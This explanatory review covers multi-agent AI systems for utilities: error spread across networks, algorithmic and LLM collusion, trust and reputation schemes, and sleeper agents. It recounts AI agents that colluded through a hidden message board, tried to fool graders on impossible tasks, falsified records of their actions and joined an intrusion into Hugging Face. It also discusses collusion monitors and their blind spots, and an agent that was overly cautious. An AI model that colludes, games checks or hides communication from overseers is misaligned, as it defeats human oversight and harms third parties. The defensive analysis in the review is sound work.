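In a star network, the hub largely determines what the other agents believe. Zheng and colleagues' groups got nine of the ten safety judgements right when the strong agent was at the hub and one when it was at the edge. The managers in Xie and colleagues' teams had a similar influence. *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors* (2026), which also compares attackers at the hub and at the edge, concludes that a group is safer when the other agents give the attacker's messages less weight. A utility rarely knows in advance which agent will be the attacker, but it can limit the weight given to any single agent's messages, including the hub's.

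Studies differ on how many links between agents a group should have. *ResMAS* (2026) describes tests on 30 random networks, where groups with more agents and more links generally withstood errors better. *Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks* (2026) cites work in which moderately sparse networks suppressed errors while passing on useful information. Both findings can be true because links can spread corrections as well as errors.

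Lee and colleagues' results suggest that how agents judge messages matters more than how many links connect them. On AIME 2025, the agents' accuracy averaged about 61 per cent at the start. With voting by stated confidence, it fell to 21 per cent on the network designed to have the fewest links and to 0 per cent on the other two. With receiver-side scoring, it ended between 59 and 61 per cent on all three.

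Extra links help more clearly when messages get lost or damaged. In *When Messages Go Wrong*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran teams of language-model agents, none of them hostile, more than 29,000 times and interfered with the messages between them. Teams with a flat layout completed 53 per cent of their tasks under these faults, compared with about 3 per cent for sequential and hierarchical teams.

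Nearly all of this advantage arose at the last handover, when one agent passes its evidence to the agent that checks it or makes the decision. The flat layout often left a second route to the same evidence. For faults at earlier stages, the layouts differed by less than one percentage point. In matched tests, switching to the flat layout fixed 19 to 27 per cent of the failed runs, while switching to a different language model fixed at most 4.5 per cent.

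About a fifth of the failures that Zhou and colleagues could fully trace gave no immediate sign of trouble, but the share was 76 per cent when messages arrived with parts missing. For example, a switching report may look complete even if it has lost the line about a repair crew still working on the circuit.

A second route helps only if no single fault can affect both routes. Zhou and colleagues found that a team could recover missing evidence while one route remained intact, but not when the fault affected every route. Two radio links to a substation that share one mast therefore count as a single route, as in the proofs about sparse networks.

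## Evidence on collusion, from fuel markets to language-model agents

The liars in those experiments tried to stop a group from working. Agents can also collude, working together smoothly against the people they should serve. Economists know collusion best from markets, where sellers can keep prices high without contacting each other.

### How two sellers collude without talking

Suppose two petrol stations face each other across a road, and drivers buy from the cheaper one. If both charge a high price, each earns 500 euros a day. If one undercuts the other by a cent, it takes all the customers and earns almost 1,000 euros that day. The other retaliates the next day, and from then on both charge a low price and earn 100 euros a day each. Undercutting therefore gains almost 500 euros once and loses 400 euros on every later day.

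Whether keeping the high price pays depends on the *discount factor* d, the value today of a euro earned tomorrow, adjusted for the chance that the situation will not last. Keeping the high price is worth 500 + 500d + 500d² and so on, or 500/(1−d). Undercutting is worth 1,000 + 100d/(1−d). Keeping the high price is at least as good if d is at least 5/9, or about 0.56. Neither station then gains by cutting its price, so the high price can last even though the stations have never spoken. Economists call this *tacit collusion*.

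More sellers make collusion harder, because each gets a smaller share of the high profits and has more to gain by undercutting. If five stations split the same business, d must be at least 0.83, and with ten, at least 0.92.

The high price is easier to sustain when rivals react quickly. If the rival needs k days to respond, the undercutter keeps its gain for k days, and the high price lasts only if dᵏ is at least 5/9. With d at 0.9, the high price survives a delay of five days but not six. Pricing software can respond within minutes. The retaliation can also be short. With the same d, two days of low prices cost the undercutter 684 euros in today's value, more than the 500 it gained, so both stations can then go back to the high price.

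This theory shows when high prices can last, but not that sellers will reach them. If both stations start with the low price, neither gains by raising its price alone. Only observation can show whether pricing software gets from low prices to high ones.

### Prices at German petrol stations

In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2020) studied real prices at German petrol stations, which must report their price changes to a public authority. Pricing software became widely available to the stations in 2017, but the data did not show which ones had bought it. The researchers inferred this from lasting shifts in how often a station changed its price, how large the changes were, and how quickly it reacted to rivals. They counted a station as an adopter if at least two of these measures shifted at about the same time.

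A station might buy software because its local market is already changing, which would distort the comparison. The researchers therefore relied on whether each brand was introducing the software elsewhere, because a station whose brand is introducing it across the country will probably get it whatever is happening in its local market.

| Situation | Effect on margins |
|---|---|
| Adopting stations on average | 9% higher |
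| No local rival | no clear effect |
| One rival, only one station adopts | no clear effect |
| One rival, both stations adopt | 28% higher |

For a station that earns 8 cents a litre, 28 per cent is a little over 2 cents. If the software had only forecast demand better, stations without a rival should have gained too. Margins rose about a year after both stations had adopted, which would fit two programs slowly learning not to undercut each other.

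A new manager or supply contract could also change how a station sets prices, so some stations counted as adopters may not have adopted pricing programs. The researchers never saw the programs' rules, so they could not tell from the data whether the programs punished price cuts.

### Learning algorithms in simulated markets

In a simulation, researchers can test for punishment directly. *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) simulates two sellers that set prices with Q-learning, a simple trial-and-error method. Each program keeps a table of how profitable each price has been after each combination of last round's prices. It usually picks the price with the best record but sometimes tries a random one, less and less often.

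The programs could not communicate, and nobody told them to cooperate. They typically earned 70 to 90 per cent of the extra profit that a perfect cartel would have made. The researchers then forced one seller to cut its price for a single round. The other cut its price in response, and both prices rose again over the next rounds. The initial price cut was unprofitable, as in the example with two days of retaliation.

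The main objection is that the programs needed hundreds of thousands of rounds to learn this. At one price change an hour, 500,000 rounds would take 57 years. The programs also try unprofitable prices while they learn, which would lose a real company money. *Artificial Collusion* (den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel, 2022) examines how the algorithm works and concludes that there is no immediate reason for alarm.

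The slow learning also makes it hard to explain the German prices with the simulation. A station that changes its price ten times a day makes fewer than 4,000 changes in a year. If the stations' software learned to collude within a year, it must have learned far more efficiently than these programs, or its makers must have built in rules that had the same effect.

### Batteries that hold back power

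Learning software can collude more easily in power markets than in petrol retailing because the same few companies trade many times a day. Suppose two battery operators buy electricity at night and sell it in the evening. The evening price starts 60 euros per megawatt-hour above the night price, and every megawatt-hour they move narrows the gap by one euro. If each operator maximises its own profit given what the other does, each moves 20 megawatt-hours, the gap shrinks to 20 euros, and each earns 400 euros. If each moves only 15, the gap shrinks to 30 euros and each earns 450 euros.

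Each operator could then earn up to about 506 euros more in one day by moving extra power, so the arrangement has the same structure as the petrol stations' high price. The arrangement can last if d is at least 0.53. Customers pay more in the evening, and the grid gets 30 megawatt-hours at its busiest time instead of 40.

In *Artificial Intelligence: Can Seemingly Collusive Outcomes Be Avoided?*, Abada and Lambin (2023) studied programs that traded a storable good, with batteries as the application. The programs had access only to past prices and their own earnings. They quickly reached decisions that looked collusive, but Abada and Lambin found that the cause may have been too little exploration. A program that stops experimenting early may never discover that moving more power would be more profitable. In that case, the price stays high without any threat of retaliation.

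The distinction matters to a regulator because programs that are stuck can be dislodged, whereas those that punish price cuts will keep doing so. Abada and Lambin found that a regulator could bring the market closer to a good outcome by intervening while the programs were learning. Like all these simulations, theirs is much simpler than a national power market, which has line limits, many types of plant and human traders.

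### Language models as sellers

The main objection to the earlier simulations was that the algorithms needed a long period of trial and error, which language models do not. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024), language models set prices in simulated markets with a few sellers. They quickly reached prices and profits above the competitive level, although nobody had told them to collude. The paper traces part of this to the models' tendency to avoid price wars, which correspond to the loss of 400 euros a day in the petrol example.

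Small, seemingly harmless changes in the instructions had a large effect on how high prices went. A company could therefore end up with colluding software without intending to, and a regulator who read the instructions might see nothing wrong. Fish and colleagues have since extended their results to auctions, the usual way to sell wholesale electricity.

Competitors can also collude by dividing a market between them. In *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024), language models did this when choosing how much of several goods to produce, just as the battery operators chose how much power to move. The owners of two power plants might similarly each leave one region or one part of the day to the other, and comparing prices within a region would not reveal it.

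Nobody has yet shown that language models collude like this in a real market, where costs change and rivals come and go. Copies of one model may also match each other's prices just because they reason alike. Copies given the same identifier matched each other for this reason when they chose whether to take part in a task. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) studies the more realistic case in which the sellers run different models. By the petrol-station calculation, differences between models could make collusion less stable, since a seller with a d of 0.5 would undercut a rival with a d of 0.9 even if the rival would rather keep prices high.

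### Collusion inside a cooperative team

Sellers are supposed to compete, so any cooperation on price is suspect. It is harder to tell when some members of a cooperative team are working together against the rest. *COLOSSEUM* (Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tested for this by giving a team of language models one shared score to maximise and measuring how the choices of a subgroup, the coalition, affected everyone's results.

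Their measure is *regret*, the number of points an agent missed by not making its best choice, given what the others did. Suppose four repair crews each have an agent that picks one of five jobs, and agents A and B have a private arrangement.

| Agent | Points earned | Best possible if the others' choices stay the same | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (coalition) | 9 | 9 | 0 |
| B (coalition) | 8 | 9 | 1 |
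| C | 4 | 7 | 3 |
| D | 5 | 6 | 1 |

The coalition's average regret is 0.5 and the others' is 2, so the *coalition advantage* is 1.5. The team earned 26 points. If the best possible plan was for C to take the fifth job, which would have earned the team 29 points, the team's overall regret is 3.

A positive advantage does not prove collusion, because C may have chosen badly on its own. The measure can also miss collusion. If A and B had claimed the two best jobs early and C and D had then made the best of what was left, every regret would be zero. The researchers therefore compared each team with a control team that had no private arrangement.

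In one of their tasks, agents for hospital departments such as triage, radiology and surgery schedule patients over a week, while another agent, the provisioner, moves supplies between hospitals. Each fully scheduled patient earns the team 1,000 points minus the hours from arrival to the end of treatment. The team loses 500 points for each missing step and 300 for each treatment without enough supplies. A patient whose treatment ends 40 hours after arrival adds 960 points, but if one department leaves out its step, the team loses 500 instead.

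The researchers told some of the agents to collude and gave them a private channel. The table shows the team's overall regret on a scale from 0, the best possible result, to 1.

| Members of the coalition | Instructed to | Overall regret |
|---|---|---|
| Including the provisioner | Raise their own score | 0.04–0.09 (same as without collusion) |
| Including the provisioner | Harm the team | 0.16–0.30 |
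| Departments only | Raise their own score | 0.07–0.19 |
| Departments only | Harm the team | 0.07–0.20 |

A hospital would have most reason to worry about the first row. Coalitions that included the provisioner usually gained an advantage over the other agents while the team's total stayed normal, so a manager who watched only the total would have missed it. In a water company, the agent that allocates pumping capacity between districts would be in a similar position.

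### What a private channel changes

Nakamura and colleagues also tested whether agents would collude without being told to. They gave two randomly chosen members of a team a private channel, described it no differently from the public one, and left the instructions unchanged. They ran this ten times with each of 19 models and compared the results with the same runs without the channel.

The paper's abstract reports that most models showed a propensity to collude, based on the pair's advantage rising in 11 of the 19 models. But if the channel had no effect and each model's advantage were equally likely to rise or fall, it would rise in 11 or more models about a third of the time. A proper test in the appendix found an average rise of 0.31 points, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −0.52 to 1.19, so the data are consistent with no effect.

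The agents' conversations did change. The language model GPT-5.4 rated how collusive they were from 0 to 5, and the average rose by 0.51, which is unlikely to be due to chance. The increase is small, since a score of 1 means very weak hints of collusion, and some of it may reflect ordinary teamwork. In one message that the paper presents as unprompted collusion, an agent says which job it will take and suggests that the two avoid duplicating work. Any second channel would give a pair more room to make such plans, and the researchers acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of secrecy from that of extra communication.

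One model, GPT-4.1 mini, did change its actions. Over 50 runs, the channel raised the pair's advantage by 2.18 points (interval 0.07 to 4.30). The researchers chose this model because its effect looked large in the first runs, which makes a chance result more likely, and they call the finding exploratory.

The gap between words and actions also appeared when the researchers told agents to collude. Copies of Kimi K2, a Chinese model, agreed on plans in private but often did not carry them out. They gained little even when they could choose their jobs first and better jobs were available. Encouraging deception and manipulation gave a coalition less advantage than simply asking it to maximise its joint score. Across the 19 models, the change in a pair's talk did not predict the change in its advantage. An auditor who reads only the messages would therefore accuse some pairs that do no harm,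 and one who checks only the results would miss pairs that are still planning.

### The message board of July 2026

In July 2026, a much larger group of agents cooperated without permission during an OpenAI test of whether its models could exploit software flaws. OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone. Two researchers from METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research then spent six days at OpenAI studying what happened.

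METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that roughly 1,200 agents had communicated through a message board they had improvised in shared software. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. About 700 of the agents joined an intrusion into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

The board began when one agent asked for help with a task it could not solve. Within hours, more than 50 agents were using the board. Their tasks differed, but many had no valid solution, and the agents tried to get a passing score anyway. They began looking together for a way to deceive the grading program, and they broke into Hugging Face mainly to learn how that program worked.

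The agents organised themselves. One took over the research notes of another that was running out of time and became a coordinator, sending about a tenth of all assignments while it was active. Agents claimed ownership of shared files, asked others to hold off, and allowed time for vetoes. After one accidentally posted under another's name, some began to sign their messages. None of this worked perfectly. One agent allowed about 40 seconds for objections to a risky plan and then went ahead, and others overwrote each other's work.

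Some agents ran experiments that would probably make them fail their own tasks, because the results might help the others. The petrol-station theory would not predict this, since it assumes that each seller cooperates only as long as it gains. METR also did not notice agents leaving the work to others. About 95 per cent of the agents in the intrusion were copies of one research model. Regulators may therefore be wrong to expect colluding programs to betray one another when they run on the same model.

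The group also shared a mistake. The agents had read that the grader would check how they obtained their answers, so most thought the answers they already had would not count. Hundreds of agents spent days on this problem, but OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the company's version of the grader made no such check.

To learn why agents joined, METR had AI models classify the reasoning logs of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. Of these, 97 wanted information about the grader and 21 wanted to help the others, with more than one motive allowed. These counts are rough because the investigators had little time to check them. The classifiers were also copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, the model that made up the other 5 per cent of the intruders, and they tended to adopt the point of view of the agents whose logs they read. OpenAI set the period METR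 investigated and could remove confidential details, though METR states that nothing important to its conclusions is missing without a note.

### A less alarming reading

Alternatively, the incident may reflect how OpenAI ran its test more than how agents behave in general. Most of the evidence for it comes from OpenAI.

- **Isolation.** The agents shared a service that was never designed to keep its users apart.
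- **Impossible tasks.** No model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and these made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. The agents had no rewarded way of giving up.
- **Training.** Attempts to get round the rules had become more common during one of the model's training runs, and the training had reinforced them. Agents had also learned in other exercises to work together, which OpenAI thinks is how the unauthorised messages began.
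- **Missing safeguards.** The monitoring and instructions that OpenAI uses for its customers were not in place.

When a model trained to cheat and to collaborate was given an impossible task and a shared notice board, it did both. Most of the agents never used the board. If OpenAI started at least 20,000 agents, the 1,200 that used it were at most 6 per cent of the total.

This reading explains the incident well, but it should only partly reassure a utility. A utility's agents will also share databases and file stores, and some will face tasks they cannot complete, such as clearing an overload with no spare line. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the intrusion, more than 90 per cent took part. A few recognised that it was wrong and refused. The incident is therefore weak evidence of how often agents will start to collude, but much stronger evidence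 of how quickly collusion can spread once a channel exists.

### Detecting and preventing collusion

High prices alone are weak evidence of collusion, because costs may be high too. Calvano and colleagues used a better test, forcing a price cut and checking whether the rival punished it. A regulator could run that test on a copy of the software before allowing its use. The test works less well for a language model, because changing the model's instructions afterward can change its prices. Penalizing the companies is also difficult, because competition law in Europe and the United States generally requires some agreement or contact between sellers, and two programs that only watch each other's prices have neither.

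Regulators could also slow down retaliation. If the two petrol stations could change their prices only once a week, a station that undercut the other would keep its gain for seven days, and with d at 0.9 the high price would collapse. But with d at 0.99, prices would have to stay fixed for 59 days to have that effect. A power market that must balance supply and demand every few minutes could not use such a rule.

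The owner of a team of agents can read their messages and set their rules, and so has more remedies. Researchers have measured the effects of four of them.

| Remedy | Source | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A language model reads the private channel and reports plans on the public one | Nakamura and colleagues | Coalition advantage fell from 3.80 to 0.42 |
| Agents see a reliable record of the facts | Nakamura and colleagues | Agents accepted a false claim in 0 of 40 cases instead of 8 |
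| A monitor reads the agents' reasoning | OpenAI | Would have raised an alarm more than a day before the intrusion |
| The instructions and software used for customers | OpenAI | Attacks on infrastructure in a test fell more than a hundredfold |

Reading the private channel worked in 40 paired runs, but the monitor had access to the channel and instructions to report any private agreement about who does which job, even a harmless one. In July, the agents built a channel that the people in charge of the response did not know about. Checking claims against a reliable record of the facts does not require finding the channel, but someone has to keep the record correct, and it only helps with claims it covers.

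The two results from OpenAI are the company's assessment of its own products. They refer to the monitor in use after the incident, when OpenAI had already improved its monitoring with hindsight. That monitor would probably have done worse against an unfamiliar kind of collusion. Reading agents' reasoning also works only if they write down their plans, as the July agents did openly while they tried to falsify the record of their actions.

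An alarm is useful only if someone acts on it. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), a security tool raised an alert on 27 June, and staff traced it to agents using a message board but let the test continue. OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity after the most severe alerts unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. That might have been fast enough on 11 July, when the agents' first success at Hugging Face came at about 4:40 a.m. and most of the agents METR studied joined hours later. Agents that control a power grid would need an automatic stop, because 30 minutes would be far too long.

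## Experiments on trust between agents

An automatic stop needs a rule for when software should no longer trust an agent. Engineers use "trust" to mean at least four things, and a system can have one without the others. Suppose a maintenance agent asks the agent that runs a substation to open breaker 12 because a crew is about to work on the line behind it.

| Kind of trust | Question | How the substation agent could answer it |
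|---|---|---|
| Verified identity | Did the maintenance agent really send this? | Check the digital signature |
| Reputation | Has the maintenance agent been reliable before? | Look up how its last 200 requests turned out |
| Confidence in the message | Is this request right? | Calculate whether the other lines can carry the load |
| Permission | May the maintenance agent have breaker 12 opened? | Look up the access rules |

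An intruder who takes over a maintenance agent can still sign messages as that agent and inherits its good record, but the intruder's request may be dangerous. A contractor's new agent may be right about the crew but have no track record or permission. A reliable agent with permission for every breaker on the site can still confuse breaker 12 with breaker 21.

### Requesting an action and carrying it out

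In *Who Speaks, Who Authorizes, Who Acts?*, Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested some of these separately. Their language-model agents could request protected actions, such as paying an expense claim, and a conventional program carried out a request only if it came with valid proof of authorisation. When the proof was invalid, Nemotron 3 Super still requested the action in 52 per cent of trials and Llama 4 Maverick in 54 per cent, while GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5 did so in less than 1 per cent. The program blocked all of these requests because it followed a fixed rule. The request rates matter more, since they show how much a substation run by Nemotron or Llama would depend on such a program.

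Labelling a claim with a verified sender did not help the models tell true claims from false ones. With the label, the share of false claims Nemotron acted on fell from 50 per cent to zero, but the share of true claims it acted on also fell, by 57 percentage points. Llama acted on 98 per cent of false claims with or without the label, and Claude acted on none.

Signed claims can be false. If the rules require signatures from any two of three agents, an intruder who controls two can authorise a false claim. In a test with Llama, false claims never led to action when the intruder controlled fewer signers than the rule required, and always did when it controlled enough. Zhu and colleagues chose Llama because it had behaved as expected in a pilot, so the result confirms how the rule works but provides little evidence about other models. They also assume that honest agents do not sign unsupported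 false claims. Three copies of one model that read the same faulty gauge might all sign a false claim.

Agents can also be too cautious. Under the two-of-three rule, Claude went ahead in only 0.8 per cent of the cases where the action was justified.

*Delegation Without Trust* (2026) proposes a strict test for such systems. Even if an attacker controls everything an agent writes, the agent must not be able to exceed the authority delegated to it or use a stolen credential from another machine, and its actions must leave a record that identifies it. By this test, the damage the maintenance agent could do depends only on its permissions, not on its good reputation.

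### The trust paradox

Agents that trust each other more may work together more smoothly but also give away more sensitive information. Xu, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *The Trust Paradox in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, tested this in 19 invented scenarios set in companies, on a deep-sea expedition and in a Mars colony. They ran 1,488 conversations in which one agent held something sensitive, such as a warehouse code, and another tried to get it. They set trust to low, default or high. In the scenario texts, the holder's instructions say that it trusts the other agent either not at all or very much.

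The *over-exposure rate* is the share of conversations in which the holder reveals more than the task requires. If a project manager needs the team's total payroll, also revealing names and salaries counts as over-exposure. *Authorisation drift* is the variance of that rate across the three trust levels. It measures how strongly exposure depends on trust, not whether an agent acted without authority.

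The table gives over-exposure rates in per cent. AgentScope, LangGraph and AutoGen are software frameworks for running teams of agents.

| Model and set-up | Low trust | Default | High trust | Drift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT, AgentScope | 5 | 34 | 41 | 0.024 |
| DeepSeek, AgentScope | 12 | 42 | 50 | 0.027 |
| Qwen, AgentScope | 13 | 37 | 56 | 0.031 |
| Llama 3 (8 billion parameters), AgentScope | 5 | 22 | 71 | 0.078 |
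| DeepSeek, LangGraph | 26 | 46 | 47 | 0.030 |
| DeepSeek, AutoGen | 38 | 55 | 56 | 0.007 |
| DeepSeek, AgentScope, secret split | 21 | 30 | 39 | 0.006 |
| DeepSeek, AgentScope, guardian | 10 | 33 | 40 | 0.017 |
| Llama 3, AgentScope, secret split | 15 | 25 | 38 | 0.009 |
| Llama 3, AgentScope, guardian | 9 | 24 | 36 | 0.013 |

Exposure rose with trust in every row. For most set-ups, the larger increase was between low and default trust, so a utility whose agents' instructions don't mention trust may already have much of this risk. Exposure also varied by framework. At low trust, DeepSeek revealed too much in 12 per cent of conversations under AgentScope and 38 per cent under AutoGen.

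Xu and colleagues conclude that LangGraph makes agents most sensitive to trust, but their figures don't support this. By their definition of drift, the three LangGraph rates give about 0.009, not 0.030, which would make LangGraph agents much less sensitive than AgentScope agents.

The experiment partly shows that models follow instructions, since being told to trust someone very much is a reason to share a secret with them. Sharing was also sensible in some scenarios. In one, a warehouse is on fire and the manager needs an employee's help to save the gold. In another, the person who stays in the submersible needs the code to let a colleague back in. Xu and colleagues count any disclosure of sensitive information as over-exposure, so they call their rates an upper bound. Control rooms face the same difficulty, because agents have the best reasons to share information during an emergency, which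 is also when an intruder can most easily justify asking for it. Exposure averaged 41 per cent for urgent or unexpected requests and 20 per cent when the other agent impersonated someone.

The last four rows of the table show results for two defences. One splits the secret among several agents, so no single agent can reveal all of it. The other adds a guardian agent, which coaches the secret's holder in confidentiality and checks each answer before the holder sends it. At high trust, both defences cut Llama's exposure rate roughly in half and DeepSeek's by about a fifth. At low trust, splitting the secret increased exposure, which Xu and colleagues attribute to the extra messages it requires.

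The paper also says that the defences do not materially reduce task success, but it reports no measurement of this. The "success rates" it gives for Llama (22, 5 and 71 per cent) are the same as Llama's over-exposure rates. Both defences add messages and delay, but nobody has measured how they affect task completion. Without a measure of task success, the experiment shows that higher trust leads to more exposure but not that it leads to better work, so it supports only half of the paradox.

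### Reputation and the late defector

A reputation system bases trust on an agent's conduct instead of a sentence in its instructions. Nipu, Mitra and colleagues (2026), in *Trust-Gated Capability Control*, use a common rule that keeps two running totals for an agent, a for checks it has passed and b for checks it has failed. After each check, both totals shrink by a *forgetting factor* γ. Then a grows by 1 if the agent passed, or b grows by a penalty ω if it failed:

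a ← γa + 1 (passed) or γa (failed)

b ← γb (passed) or γb + ω (failed)

trust = a / (a + b)

Suppose γ is 0.9, ω is 3, both totals start at 1, and an agent loses its permission when trust falls below 0.55. The maintenance agent reports honestly for 50 rounds, which brings a to 9.95 and b almost to zero, so its trust is almost 1. It then starts sending false reports, and the checks catch every one.

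| Round | a | b | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 9.95 | 0.01 | 1.00 |
| 51 | 8.96 | 3.00 | 0.75 |
| 52 | 8.06 | 5.70 | 0.59 |
| 53 | 7.26 | 8.13 | 0.47 |

The agent loses its permission after its third false report. Less forgetting lets its 50 good rounds protect it for longer, but more forgetting puts honest agents at a disadvantage. The next table adds an honest agent that randomly fails one check in ten because of a noisy sensor.

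| Forgetting factor | False reports before the defector loses permission | Share of time the honest agent lacks permission |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no forgetting) | 14 | almost none |
| 0.98 | 8 | less than 0.1% |
| 0.9 | 3 | about 7% |
| 0.7 | 1 | about 18% |

The honest agent's trust averages around 0.75 with any of these factors, but fast forgetting lets a short run of bad luck push it below the limit. With a factor of 0.7, a single failed check takes a perfect record from 1.00 to 0.44. The heavier penalty for failures helps against defectors. Without it or any forgetting, an agent with 50 good rounds could send 41 false reports before losing its permission.

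These figures assume that checks catch every false report. If they miss half, the 8 false reports in the second row become about 20. A patient attacker can also stay just above the limit. With a factor of 0.98, an agent that sends one false report every five rounds never loses its permission. No reputation system can prevent the first harmful act by an agent with a clean record, and at a substation one such act may be all an intruder needs.

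*Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) warns that an agent can earn a good reputation by accepting only simple, low-risk tasks. It therefore distinguishes reputation, an agent's public record, from trust, the level each user requires for a particular job. For example, 500 correct meter readings would not by themselves qualify an agent to open a breaker.

### Sleeper agents in language-model teams

In *DynaTrust*, Li, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested a similar rule on teams of language models that write software. Some members were *sleeper agents*, which behave well until a trigger makes them harmful. A small model screens each instruction between agents and passes doubtful ones to a jury of agents, whose votes are weighted by their trust scores and stated confidence. The system isolates any agent whose trust score falls below 0.3 and replaces it with a copy that has a clean memory.

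| Defence | Attacks blocked (%) | Ordinary tasks completed (%) | Harmless tasks flagged (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 85.4 | not applicable |
| Isolate after any failed check | 94.8 | 66.5 | 15.3 |
| Gradual trust score | 92.4 | 84.9 | 2.2 |

The gradual score blocked almost as many attacks as instant isolation and lost much less useful work, as the forgetting example would suggest. But in a longer run of 100 turns, an agent that first attacked by turn 7 stayed on the team until turn 69. That delay might be tolerable in a software project, where tests and reviews come before release, but a breaker operation takes effect immediately.

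The method requires a majority of honest jurors and a central coordinator. Replacing an agent with a clean copy helps only if the attack is in the old agent's memory. If the trigger is in the model itself, or the intruder still has access to the machine, the replacement will also be compromised, but it will start with a trust score of about 0.95.

### Turning a trust score into permissions

A single score can hide that an agent's facts have become unreliable while it remains polite, stays in its role and follows procedure. Nipu and colleagues therefore keep five scores, for accuracy, cooperative behaviour, keeping to a role, social accountability and compliance with institutional rules. They combine these in three steps.

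1. A low score in one area reduces the scores that depend on it. If accuracy is a prerequisite for everything else, an agent with poor accuracy gets little credit for good behaviour.
2. A formula averages the five results in a way that gives most influence to the lowest.
3. The agent receives a permission only if this composite is above the limit for that action, and any individual scores that the action requires are above their own limits. The controller repeats the test at every step and withdraws the permission when the agent no longer passes.

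The formula in the second step is a *power mean*, which raises each score to a negative power p, averages the results, and takes the p-th root. As p becomes more negative, the composite approaches the lowest score, which is the *weakest-link limit*. Suppose the maintenance agent scores 0.3 for accuracy and 0.9 in the other four areas. Its ordinary average is 0.78. With equal weights and p at −6, as in the paper's simulation, its composite is 0.39 even before the reduction in the first step. If the limit were 0.55, the agent would lose a permission that the ordinary average would let it keep.

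Nipu and colleagues prove that, with any fixed weights, the composite score cannot exceed the lowest score by more than a known factor, which is about 1.3 in this example. An agent therefore cannot make up for a collapse in accuracy by behaving well. They describe this as breaking the trust paradox, but the proof assumes that someone has an informative check for each of the five areas, and detecting a problem is usually the hard part. An agent that reports false gauge readings keeps a high accuracy score if nobody can compare the readings with anything else.

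The paper's simulation contains one agent and no language model. A random number generator decides whether the agent passes each check. From step 80, the agent passes only 30 per cent of its accuracy checks, down from about 90, and over 400 runs it loses its permission an average of 3.1 steps later. This is suspiciously fast, because under the paper's own rule the accuracy score alone should take about ten steps to fall from 0.75 to the limit of 0.55. The composite score was therefore probably close to the limit before the agent's accuracy dropped. If so, honest agents would also sometimes lose their permissions, but the paper does not report how often. It also does not test several agents working together, or whether anyone can measure something like social accountability reliably.

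The scheme treats all permissions the same except for their limits. *SoK* (2025), a review of research on agent permissions, proposes a way to set such limits. The system would grant a request only if the request's estimated risk is below the current level of trust. Reading data would usually count as low-risk, and anything that can affect critical infrastructure as high-risk.

### Vehicles, sensors and microgrids under attack

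Engineers have used reputation in networks of small devices for much longer than in teams of language models. In simulations with 10 to 100 cars, *A trust management framework for vehicular ad hoc networks* (2024) gives every car a starting score of 0.9 and penalizes each false traffic report more heavily than the last. After three false reports, a roadside unit sets the car's score to 0.05 and blocks it from the network. This limit catches cars that alternate between honest and false reports, but it would also block an honest car with a bad sensor.

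Such alternation is called an *on-off attack*. *Secured Traffic Monitoring in VANET* (2019) reports that one reputation scheme for vehicles is vulnerable to it. The paper also reports that schemes relying on ratings from nearby cars are vulnerable to false praise and false accusations, and fail when most of the cars are hostile. *A Survey of Security Threats and Trust Management* (2026) also lists *Sybil attacks*, in which one attacker poses as many vehicles. Reputation therefore depends on verified identity, since an agent that can take a new name can discard its bad record.

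*Achieving Trust-Based and Privacy-Preserving Customer Selection in Ubiquitous Computing* (2019) shows how quickly an on-off attacker can regain trust. A device behaved well for five tasks and reached a score of 0.82, then gave false feedback. Without a forgetting factor, its score was back to 0.80 after four more tasks. With one, the same misconduct tripped a circuit breaker at the sixth task, and the score then rose slowly.

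A cleverer attacker may misbehave constantly but only slightly. The method in *A Robust Trust Establishment Scheme for Wireless Sensor Networks* (Ishmanov, Kim and Nam, 2015) therefore measures both how often and how badly a sensor misbehaves. If a sensor falsifies 10 per cent of its readings in every period, a trust score based on the amount alone would be 0.9. Giving equal weight to frequency lowers the score to 0.45, because the sensor misbehaves in every period. An honest sensor with a permanent 10 per cent fault would get the same score, unless engineers set the method to ignore errors of that size. Ishmanov and colleagues report that their method detects on-off attacks better than earlier ones but raises more false alarms.

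Units in a microgrid can rely less on reputation, because neighbours can sometimes check what a unit is doing now instead of what it did in the past. In *A Distributed Malicious Agent Detection Scheme for Resilient Power Apportioning in Microgrids* (2024), energy units detected hostile members within seconds in both attacks tested, using real control hardware connected to a simulated grid. *Resilient Distributed Energy Management for Systems of Interconnected Microgrids* (2018) identifies microgrids that do not carry out the agreed plan, but assumes a limit on the number of hostile neighbours. That limit may not hold in a cascading failure. *Distributed Resilient Secondary Control for Microgrids with Attention-based Weights* (2024) points out that an honest unit may then have more misbehaving neighbours than normal ones.

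### When communication is lost

The language-model experiments on trust all ran with working links between agents, so the effect of a failed link has to be inferred from how each design treats silence. Suppose an honest agent has passed 50 checks in a row when a storm cuts its radio link. The next table shows how many rounds of silence it takes for the agent to lose its permission, using the same penalty and limit as before.

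| Treatment of silence | Forgetting factor 0.98 | Forgetting factor 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the score unchanged | never | never |
| Let the score fade toward 0.5 | 246 | 37 |
| Count each missing report as a failure | 8 | 3 |

The second row follows a sensor-network scheme, described in *A Survey on Reputation and Trust-Based Systems for Wireless Communication Networks* (2010), that adds 1 to each total before calculating trust. As the history fades, the added 1s dominate and the score approaches one half. In the last row, the storm makes the honest agent lose its permission as fast as sabotage would. But if the score stays unchanged, an intruder who takes over the agent during the outage inherits its full reputation.

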